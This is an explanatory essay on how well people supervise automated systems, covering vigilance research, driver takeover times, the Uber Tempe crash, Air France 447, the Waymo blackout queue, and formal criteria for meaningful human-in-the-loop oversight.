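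But people also do things this simple model leaves out. They look at fewer objects when targets are rare, and *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) notes that they seem to stop searching sooner. They therefore gather less evidence, whereas the ideal observer has the same evidence every time. Their threshold also depends on how common they *believe* faults to be. An operator who has never seen a particular fault may greatly underestimate its probability, and more uneventful work will not correct that belief.

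### Is a missed fault a sign of complacency?

If an ideal observer can miss 90% of faults, a missed fault is poor evidence of carelessness. In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected to the term "complacency" on similar grounds. They argued that an operator with several things to watch should look less often at the reliable ones, and that even someone who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs. To show that an operator is complacent, a researcher would have to know how often the operator should have looked.

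Suppose that each check costs $1 of an operator's time, an unnoticed fault costs $200 an hour, and a fault occurs once every 100 hours on average and lasts until someone checks. Checking every *T* hours costs 1/*T* dollars an hour. A fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, which adds 1/100 × 200 × *T*/2, or *T* dollars an hour. The total is lowest when *T* is 1, so the operator should check every hour. If faults become 100 times rarer, the total is 1/*T* + *T*/100, and the operator should check every ten hours. The average fault then goes unnoticed for five hours, up from 30 minutes, even though the operator is checking as often as the costs justify.

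In their 2010 review of complacency, Parasuraman and Manzey accept part of this. According to Merritt and colleagues, they say that shifting attention to manual tasks may be rational, particularly when the automation is very reliable. They still use "complacency" for checking that falls short of some standard and harms performance. Inattention can be measurable and dangerous even if the person had good reasons for it.

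The two sides seem to differ mostly about who sets the standard. An operator's rate of checking may be reasonable given everything that he or she has experienced, and still be too low given what a failure would cost. In the example above, an operator who has seen no faults in 1,000 hours might sensibly check less often, even if the true rate is one per 100 hours. (That would be very bad luck, but with a fault that occurs once in a million hours, it is what nearly every operator will experience.)

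Few experiments calculate how often people should have checked the automation. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation and compared it with earlier data. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model recommended, which looks like complacency. However, they became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made them less efficient.

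Trust may also be a poor guide to who will stop checking. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would monitor automation in imaginary high-workload situations. Of the questionnaires they tried, only a new set of questions about attitudes to monitoring correlated significantly with the answers (−0.42 with hypothetical complacency). An older, widely used questionnaire, which deals mainly with trust in particular technologies, did not. Because people were predicting their own behavior, the result is weak evidence of what they would do at a real console.

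Accident investigators should be careful about calling a crew complacent, because the word implies that a more conscientious crew would have caught the fault. If the fault was rare, hard to recognise and competing with urgent work for the crew's attention, that may be false, and replacing or scolding the crew will not help much. Where an operator has only seconds to correct a fault, the harm from a delay would justify almost constant checking, but Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies that found people cannot sustain attention efficiently for hours.

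### Mind wandering

Unlike the ideal observer, real operators get bored, and researchers have recently tried to measure how much their attention drifts and what effect this has.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else.

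People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and their accuracy fell further when targets were rare. The group that rarely saw targets also reported more mind wandering in displays with a target. Of the statistical models compared, the best model of how often people found the target included mind wandering but not how common targets were.

The paper's title is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports. On one measure of predictive accuracy, the best model was practically tied with models that included both causes, and Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect. Nobody can randomly assign people to daydream, so something else, such as tiredness, may have caused both the daydreaming and the misses. A target that appears in 10% of displays is also common by aviation standards.

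Still, the pattern of errors suggests that mind wandering and rarity impair detection in different ways. Rarity reduces both hits and false alarms, as a higher threshold would. Mind wandering reduced hits but increased false alarms, which looks more like a loss of sensitivity. An operator whose attention has drifted may therefore have both a high threshold and weak evidence, and perform worse than the calculation above suggests.

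Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested whether more reliable automation makes the mind wander more. Sixteen volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA each supervised an autopilot steering a drone around obstacles in two sessions of about 50 minutes. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40% of the encounters in one session and 7% in the other. Every couple of minutes, a question about what the volunteer had been thinking appeared on a second screen.

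The volunteers trusted the more reliable autopilot more, giving it an average trust rating of 3.8 out of 5, against 2.9 for the other. But reliability had no significant effect on how often they thought about unrelated matters. These thoughts became more common over time, rising from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. When their minds had wandered, the volunteers had slightly smaller pupils, blinked more and rated the task as less demanding.

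This is evidence against the idea that people daydream because they trust the machine, but the experiment was not a strong test. The volunteers had to click twice per encounter to acknowledge the autopilot's actions, which would have kept them involved. Even the better autopilot failed five times in under an hour, and Gouraud and colleagues concede that complacency may take longer to develop than their sessions lasted.

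The effect on detection is also unclear. The paper appears to have swapped its detection figures, since it reports that volunteers found about 23 errors in the session that had only five. If the figures were swapped, volunteers caught 92% of the reliable autopilot's errors and 87% of the unreliable one's. An orange circle appeared around an obstacle as a warning when the drone came too close, which probably raised both figures.

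How much people interact with automation may matter more than how reliable it is. In an airline-simulator study by Casner and Schooler, described in a review by Gouraud and colleagues, pilots flew an approach with different levels of automation. When they had more automation and nothing to do, they were more likely to think about unrelated matters. They could have used the time that automation freed to plan the rest of the flight, but they spent much of it on other things.

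### Telling disengagement from loss of vigilance

Operators can become worse at monitoring because they have had nothing to do for a while or because they have been monitoring for too long. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to try to distinguish these causes in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. They use "disengagement" to mean putting less mental effort into the task and "vigilance" to mean the ability to stay alert over time.

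In one study, twelve people watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes. Whenever the autopilot made a significant change to altitude, speed, heading or flaps, they had to judge whether it went in the same direction as the previous change. The gaps between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. Short gaps were the most common, so that waiting longer did not make a change more predictable. The researchers treated long gaps as a cause of disengagement and total time on the task as a cause of lower vigilance.

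After longer gaps, people responded more slowly but no less accurately. The slowdown was small, roughly a quarter of a second between the shortest gap and the longest. They had also been moving their eyes less and looking at each point for longer in the seconds before a change. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, but their responses did not slow down.

Ficarella and colleagues excluded the cases in which people did not respond at all, about 10% of the total by their count, so "no less accurate" applies only to the changes people responded to. In some of the excluded cases, people may have failed to notice the change, which is the most serious kind of error.

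The eye movements also predicted individual responses poorly. A statistical classifier that used them to predict whether the next response would be fast or slow was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. That accuracy is enough to show a connection but far too low for deciding whether an operator is fit to take over.

The signs of disengagement also differed between the two eye-tracking experiments. Mind wandering came with more blinking in the ONERA volunteers and no clear change in eye movements, whereas Ficarella and colleagues found slightly less blinking and fewer eye movements after long gaps. This may reflect different measures, since one experiment relied on people's reports of their thoughts and the other inferred disengagement from the length of the wait. The samples were 16 and 12 people, so it would be unwise to build a warning system on either pattern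 yet.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people watch less as machines do more, automation should help in normal operation but make failures harder to handle. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey looked for this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. More automation went with better routine performance and a lower workload, but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves.

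Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that this applies to complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two.

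They also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. Automating more of the operators' procedures had no effect on their performance or workload. It considerably improved their awareness of the situation, although the meta-analysis would predict a decline.

Jamieson and Skraaning suspect the concept of a "level" of automation is at fault. Control room operators combine many automatic devices in different ways, and these combinations don't form a single scale from less to more automation. They cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had defined rigid levels for their pilots and later abandoned them. Pilots can select the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features independently, so the combinations didn't fit a single scale there either.

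The ranking method records whether an effect goes up or down, but not how large it is. It also counts a difference that is not statistically significant as a tie, so a small experiment with experts can score zero even if the automation affected them. Experiments with experts are more likely to be small because experts are harder to recruit than students.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 to a fuller account of the control-room work. They accepted that it had found no effect of more automation, but said it did not properly test the trade-off. The comparison in Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier paper has a similar weakness. It covers five studies with non-student participants, including their own, but only one reports how well people performed after returning to manual control. That study, with air traffic controllers, found no effect.

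The trade-off is therefore fairly well supported for people who learned a simple task a few hours earlier. For experienced operators, there is only one result, which isn't enough to show whether the trade-off exists.

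## What happens when the person is suddenly needed

Poor monitoring may do no harm for years, until the automation reaches a limit and someone has to take over. A *takeover* is the transfer of control from the automation to a person, and each of its five stages takes time.

| Stage | What the person does | What can delay it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Realises that something is wrong | A late alert, or none |
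| Look | Turns to the road or the right instrument | Attention on another task |
| Understand | Works out what is happening | An unfamiliar fault or misleading displays |
| Decide | Chooses a response | Conflicting explanations |
| Act | Carries it out and waits for the machine to respond | Braking distance, slow controls |

The person has to get through all five stages before the harm becomes unavoidable. In real takeovers, the stages overlap and people sometimes act before they understand what is happening, but the division helps to show where the time went.

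*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in Delft in which a car driving itself at 100 km/h asked the driver to take over seven seconds before reaching a crash ahead. Braking fairly hard, at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 55 metres to stop from that speed. It would cover that distance in two seconds at full speed, so a driver who brakes without steering has about five seconds for the first four stages. A driver who brakes after three seconds stops with 56 metres to spare, while one who brakes after six seconds hits the obstacle at about 70 km/h.

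Much of the delay can come from understanding the situation and deciding what to do. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. When the program failed, people took longer to decide for themselves, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from active to passive processing, because following a decision takes less thought than making one.

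This supports Bainbridge's argument that people understand a process better when they control it, but the evidence comes from a laboratory task, and the explanation is inferred from the pattern of results.

### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on handing control back to drivers. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. In a meta-analysis it cites, covering 520 cases from the literature, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

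Designers can't safely plan for the average driver, because a few people take much longer than the rest. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some of those drivers may have seen no reason to hurry. People seem to use the time they have. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers took an average of 2.1 seconds when they had five seconds to respond and 2.9 seconds when they had seven. A fast response may therefore only mean that the request came late.

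A takeover also continues after the driver's first input. Liang and colleagues found that, on average, studies recommended giving drivers about six seconds more than the 2.65 seconds they took to respond. If the warning comes much earlier than that, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

Reported response times are shorter on real roads than in simulators. Across 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. This is probably because the manufacturers' figures came from test drivers, whose job was to watch the road. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a customer reading a book would take over.

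Drivers may also respond faster in simulators than they would in ordinary use. In the Delft experiment, participants had a ten-minute practice drive, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over, so responding was a frequent, expected task rather than a rare one. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) acknowledges that some participants in its own simulator experiments could roughly predict when they would have to take over, and that real drivers, who seldom have to, might respond more slowly.

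Wang and Zhou studied takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars, which need constant supervision. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, so many of these drivers had noticed the need themselves. Wang and Zhou also examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was shorter in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before.

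That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because when one car is closing on another, the time to collision keeps falling until the driver has braked enough, however well the driver responds. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover on average. The data include only takeovers, so they would leave out any driver who should have taken over but never did.

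Some cars warn the driver too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests of two vehicles whose automatic steering reached its limits. One issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even the test drivers' average response time of 1.14 seconds would have been too slow.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

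On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data.

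| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 | Other | The system predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | The system again predicted no movement |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Its predictions alternated too, but none put her in the car's path |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | It predicted no movement, then movement along the next lane |
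| 1.5 | Other | It planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | It recognised an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and could estimate her path only from what objects of the new type usually do. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for instance, would probably travel along the lane. The system could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators had occasionally encountered people doing so.

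Uber built in the delay between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Whenever avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave no alert when that second began. If the maximum permitted braking could still prevent the crash afterwards, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

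Both gaps in oversight described earlier were present. The one-second delay was an unsupervised function, because it began silently and ended too late for anyone to respond. Emergency braking was a rare human duty, and Uber relied on the operator to perform it without a prompt.

The operator looked down at a phone streaming a television show about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The steering input came about a second later, which is quick compared with responses in the takeover studies. Nearly all the delay came from the time it took the operator to look up and notice the danger.

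The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking. This estimate looks cautious because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the car's stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the time left before impact. A car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. Allowing for that gives the operator nearly another second, though the brakes would need some of it to reach full force.

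The Volvo's own safety system might have prevented the crash without the operator's help. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that the car's automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 of them and hitting her at below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a separate track test with a dummy gave similar results. Uber had switched this system off during automated driving because its radar might interfere with Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize one command over another if the two systems conflicted.

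The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing cause. The operator had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, well beyond ordinary wandering attention. Uber's in-car cameras would have shown this, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one five months before the crash.

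A more diligent operator would probably have prevented this crash, but Uber would still have been relying on one person to stay ready for an emergency that hardly ever came, on a route its cars had driven about 50,000 times. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and phased out the one-second delay.

### Air France flight 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had much more time than the operator in Tempe, and noticed at once that something was wrong. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. It was over the Atlantic at night, at about 35,000 feet, and the captain had left the cockpit to rest. The French accident investigator BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) finds that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became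 inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected.

At the same time, the aircraft changed its *control law*, the rules its computers use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. It switched from *normal law*, in which the computers stop a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall, to *alternate law*, which lacks this protection. It also responded differently when the pilots rolled it. The two copilots therefore had to take over an aircraft that no longer behaved as it had a moment earlier.

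The pilot flying took the controls immediately, made large movements to correct a roll and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. About 11 seconds after the disconnection, the other pilot said they had lost the airspeed readings, and soon afterwards he mentioned alternate law. Neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure.

A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying needed to lower the nose to recover, but kept raising it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already stalled and falling at around 10,000 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone aboard.

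In terms of the five stages, the crew noticed the problem within a second or two and acted almost as quickly, but never understood it. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But the pilot flying was using the right-hand display, where the other pilot had unintentionally prolonged the false reading by changing the display's source.

BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. Several cues could have suggested this:

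- The noise of the air and the shaking of a stall can resemble the effects of high speed.
- A message gave a maximum speed but no minimum.
- An arrow on the speed display indicated acceleration.
- The flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, at times indicated that the nose should go up.

The pilot flying reduced power at one point and tried to extend the speedbrakes, which would make sense if the aircraft were too fast, but also applied full power, which is a response to a stall. The stall warning was confusing too. It stopped when the measured speeds became too low for the system to accept as valid. When the pilot flying later pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action would have seemed to make matters worse.

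BEA attributes the violence of the first movements to startle, a sudden shock that disrupts thinking and coordination. This explanation is plausible for the first few seconds. BEA admits it is harder to explain why the pilot flying kept pulling up. It offers several possibilities, including attention fixed on the roll, mental overload and an earlier wish to climb above the clouds, but can't establish which is right.

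Other crews had reacted similarly. The BEA studied earlier cases in which airliners lost their speed readings in cruise, and almost all the crews who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. None of those flights crashed, so confusion does not by itself lead to disaster. Flight 447 differed from them in the long climb that followed.

The captain's return shows how hard it is to join an emergency halfway through. The copilots told him they had lost control and tried everything, but he had not seen the speed readings fail or the aircraft climb. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who could arrive early, he returned when the aircraft was already falling. BEA thinks that by then only a very determined crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered the aircraft.

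All three pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous two flying seasons, but that exercise had not included the long series of messages that appeared on the night. (A later section deals with training for surprise.)

### Too few people during the San Francisco blackout

A takeover can also fail because too few people are available, even if they are all alert and competent. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Driverless taxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes across the city.

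The robotaxis belonged to Waymo. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

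Remote staff advise the car but do not drive it. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told a US senator that it had never used remote driving to perform driving tasks. Some staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but this had happened only in training. A person was therefore in the loop for these confirmations, and the cars blocked the streets while waiting for an answer.

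SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised a March 2026 public hearing on the blackout. It reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to reply, in one case taking almost an hour.

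Fortune reported that Waymo had only hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so the count of 1,500 may include some cars more than once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the problem was a failure of operational management and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as cars began to have trouble.

### Why the queue grew

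Some invented numbers show how a service with plenty of staff can fail so quickly. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once an hour, and a person takes 30 seconds to answer. The work arriving each hour is

1,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds, or about 8.3 hours

which keeps about eight people busy. With 15 people on duty, the service runs smoothly. If requests arrive independently and at random, a standard queueing formula predicts that only about 3% of them have to wait at all, for an average of about five seconds.

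If a blackout causes each car to send ten requests an hour, the company receives 10,000 requests an hour, but 15 people can answer only 15 × 120 = 1,800 of them. The backlog grows by 8,200 an hour, and the company would need at least 84 people to keep up.

In practice the backlog would stop growing sooner, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. If every car stops until someone replies, the queue levels off when the moving cars send requests as fast as the staff can answer them. Each moving car sends ten requests an hour and the staff can answer 1,800, so 180 cars are moving at that point. The other 820 are stopped, for an average of about 27 minutes each time. About 750 cars have stopped after the first quarter of an hour.

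Doubling the staff to 30, halving the number of requests, or halving the time per answer would each get only 360 cars moving.

A manager would find no hint of this in the company's ordinary records. If 1,000 cars ask for help independently, about once an hour each, the hourly total is usually between about 940 and 1,060. Random variation would practically never take it to 1,800, so after looking at months of normal operation, the manager might conclude that 15 people were too many. The blackout made every car ask at the same time for the same reason, and staffing for the average, even with a generous margin, fails when rare requests share a cause in this way.

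The real queue may have been worse than this simple model. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar, suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could create spiralling delays beyond those caused by a lack of staff. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Smith was speculating about Waymo's system from outside, but a queue that treats each car separately would not account for which cars are blocking others.

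Official figures on staffing are sparse. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for about 43 cars. If an answer took 30 seconds, as in the invented example, 70 staff could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per car. The staffing figure is worldwide and dates from two months after the blackout, so it does not establish how many people were available to San Francisco that day. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when the company would increase its capacity.

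Other companies besides Waymo have remote staff. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven operators of automated vehicles and criticised a lack of transparency and wide variation in safety practices across the industry.

Since the blackout, Waymo has worked to reduce the number of requests and handle them better. It announced software updates that give cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. At the hearing, it also described more training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

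The software change should shorten the queue, but partly by removing human checks on the car's decisions. Waymo says it introduced these confirmations out of caution when its service was new. The risk of dropping them depends on how often staff corrected the car, and Waymo's account of the blackout gives no figures on this.

More staff would not help if the connection failed. Smith points out that if the power cut had taken down wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote assistance. What a car does while it waits, especially where it stops, would then matter more than how many people are on duty.

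## Deciding, function by function, whether a person can make a difference

Records of normal operation contain little about rare events, so designers have to look for gaps in oversight another way. One way is to list every function in every mode, along with every task left to a person, and answer seven questions about each:

1. What triggers it, and could a faulty sensor or an unrelated event trigger it too?
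2. How often does this happen?
3. What is the worst result if it goes wrong?
4. How much time does a person have between the first sign of trouble and the point where harm is unavoidable?
5. What does the person see during that time?
6. What can the person change?
7. What happens if no one responds?

The list should come from the design documents, software and manuals.

In this invented example, a waterworks cleans river water for a town. By day, one operator supervises it from a control room. At night, the operator is on call at home, 45 minutes away, and alarms go to a phone.

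| | Chlorine dosing | Filter cleaning | Burst-pipe shutoff | Chemical spill upstream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts | The system | The system, once the operator picks a time | The system | The operator |
| Trigger | The chlorine reading drifts | A filter starts to clog | Flow into the town jumps | The river authority phones |
| Frequency | Every few minutes | Weekly | Every 3 years | Every 10 years |
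| Worst result | Unsafe water reaches the town | A filter goes out of use | Firefighters lose their water | Solvent gets into the plant, which closes for days |
| Time available | 6 hours | 1 day | 20 seconds | 30 minutes |
| What the operator sees | The reading, and an alarm if it is abnormal | A request showing the filter's condition | "Valve closed", after it has closed | Nothing on the screens |
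| What the operator can change | The dose | When to clean | Nothing until the valve has closed, and reopening it takes 40 minutes | The source of the water, by closing the river intake |
| If no one responds | Dosing continues as before | The filter switches itself off | The town stays without water | The plant keeps taking in river water |

The next step is to compare the time available with the time a person would need to notice, look, understand, decide and act. Chlorine dosing and filter cleaning both pass this test. Even at night, the operator can drive in and correct the chlorine dose with about five hours to spare.

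The burst-pipe shutoff is an unsupervised function that, like MCAS, relies on a single measurement. It closes the main valve when a flow meter shows a sudden jump, which usually means a pipe has burst. But firefighters opening several hydrants would cause the same jump, and the shutoff would cut off their water. A cancel button would hardly help, because the operator would have only 20 seconds to find out whether there was a fire.

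Responding to a spill is a rare human duty. By day, the operator needs perhaps five minutes to take the call and close the intake. At night, the drive alone takes 45 minutes, so nobody can respond in time, even though the emergency plan assigns the duty to someone. A list that covered only the daytime mode would not show this problem.

The table is useful only if its answers are accurate. Boeing's engineers could have filled one in for MCAS and still missed the danger by entering three seconds as the time a pilot needs to respond. Estimates of human response should come from trials with ordinary operators who don't know what is about to happen. Considering each function separately can also miss combinations, such as a burst pipe during a spill.

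### Does the person's answer change anything?

A person may have plenty of time to respond and still have no influence, for instance because the system requests an answer and then ignores it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal test for this, based on the oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continues with the answer. In this test, the oracle is a person.

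The program's possible runs form a tree that forks wherever the person could give different answers. For each answer *a* to a question, *S*(*a*) is the set of final outcomes that are still possible afterwards. The question is a *real query* if *S*(*a*) ≠ *S*(*b*) for at least two answers *a* and *b*. Stopping the system does not count as an outcome, so a stop button alone does not make a query real.

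Chiodo and colleagues use this test to distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner:

- **Trivial monitoring:** there are no real queries. The planner offers one route, and the driver can take it or ignore it.
- **Endpoint action:** there is one real query, at the end, and the answer is the result. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one.
- **Involved interaction:** there are several real queries, perhaps with no fixed limit. The driver wants to visit a sibling, and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage, computing between questions. It may end up suggesting the train.

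In mathematical terms, an endpoint action is a many-one reduction, which consults the oracle once and returns its answer. An involved interaction is a Turing reduction, which can consult the oracle repeatedly and keep computing in between.

An auditor can't always judge the questions one at a time. Suppose a program is trying to guess a whole number *n*, the sum of two unknown whole numbers *m* and *k*. It first asks whether *m* is even. Either answer leaves every value of *n* possible, so this question is not real. It then asks whether *k* is even. This question is real because the answer settles whether *n* is odd or even, but it would not be real without the first.

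Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible. Each question put to the person gives them some insight into what the machine is doing and another chance to catch a mistake.

The test is weakest in how it treats stopping. Under it, a Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode who can only confirm or refuse a shot has no real query to answer, yet a refusal could have prevented at least one of the friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine can be crucial to safety. For a safety analysis, it seems better to count "the system does nothing" as an outcome whenever doing nothing has consequences.

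### What the formal test leaves out

The oracle in the formal model answers instantly, so the model cannot represent the 20 seconds or 30 minutes in the waterworks table. The model also leaves out the limits of human attention. Answering 20 yes-or-no questions is formally much the same as choosing from a list of 2²⁰ options, but no one could read a list of about a million routes. A query can also be real even if it gains nothing from the operator's judgement, as when a system asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and uses the answer.

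In the Notre-Dame fire of April 2019, the alarm system left a person with a real question to answer, and the response still went badly. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the system detected the fire but did not show the monitoring office exactly where it was. French fire alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, so an employee on the third day of the job had to send a guard to check. The climb to the cathedral's attic took six minutes, but the guard went to the attic of the building next door. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

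Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, cover more of what went wrong here. They consider a supervisor effective if and only if the supervisor meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the supervisor can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** the supervisor knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve.
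- **Self-control:** the supervisor can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** the supervisor wants to reduce the risk.

The employee at Notre-Dame had a telephone and presumably wanted to save the cathedral, but did not know where the fire was.

Time affects these conditions indirectly. Sterz and colleagues point out that a supervisor who has only a few seconds can lack knowledge and, in extreme cases, any power to act. They treat attention as part of self-control. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, they count the oversight as ineffective, which places the fault in the job rather than the worker. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accordingly recommends giving supervisors stimulating tasks and autonomy, though this is hard to do for a duty that arises once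 in ten years.

The seven questions cover most of these conditions but not the person's intentions, so an eighth is worth adding: what does the person lose by intervening? Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report each time they overrule a system may leave some bad results alone.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient. The ideal observer in the earlier calculation was willing, attentive and able to report faults, but missed about 90 in 100. Whether that observer knew enough to be effective depends on how many misses are tolerable, which someone has to decide for each function.

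### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which the human decision was largely a formality. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan and gives the scores to banks, which decide whether to lend. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similar effects on people.

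SCHUFA argued that it made no such decisions because the banks decided independently. The National Law Review reports that the court disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, explains that the court relied on the referring German court's factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

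Chiodo and colleagues describe this as an endpoint action that degraded into trivial monitoring. Formally, the bank had a real decision to make, because it was free to lend to someone with a low score. The court looked at what banks did in practice, which is a better guide to whether the human decision mattered.

But a high rate of agreement can also mislead. If a score were right 99% of the time, even a careful bank would follow it about 99% of the time. To tell care from rubber-stamping, one would have to look at what the bank does when the score is wrong.

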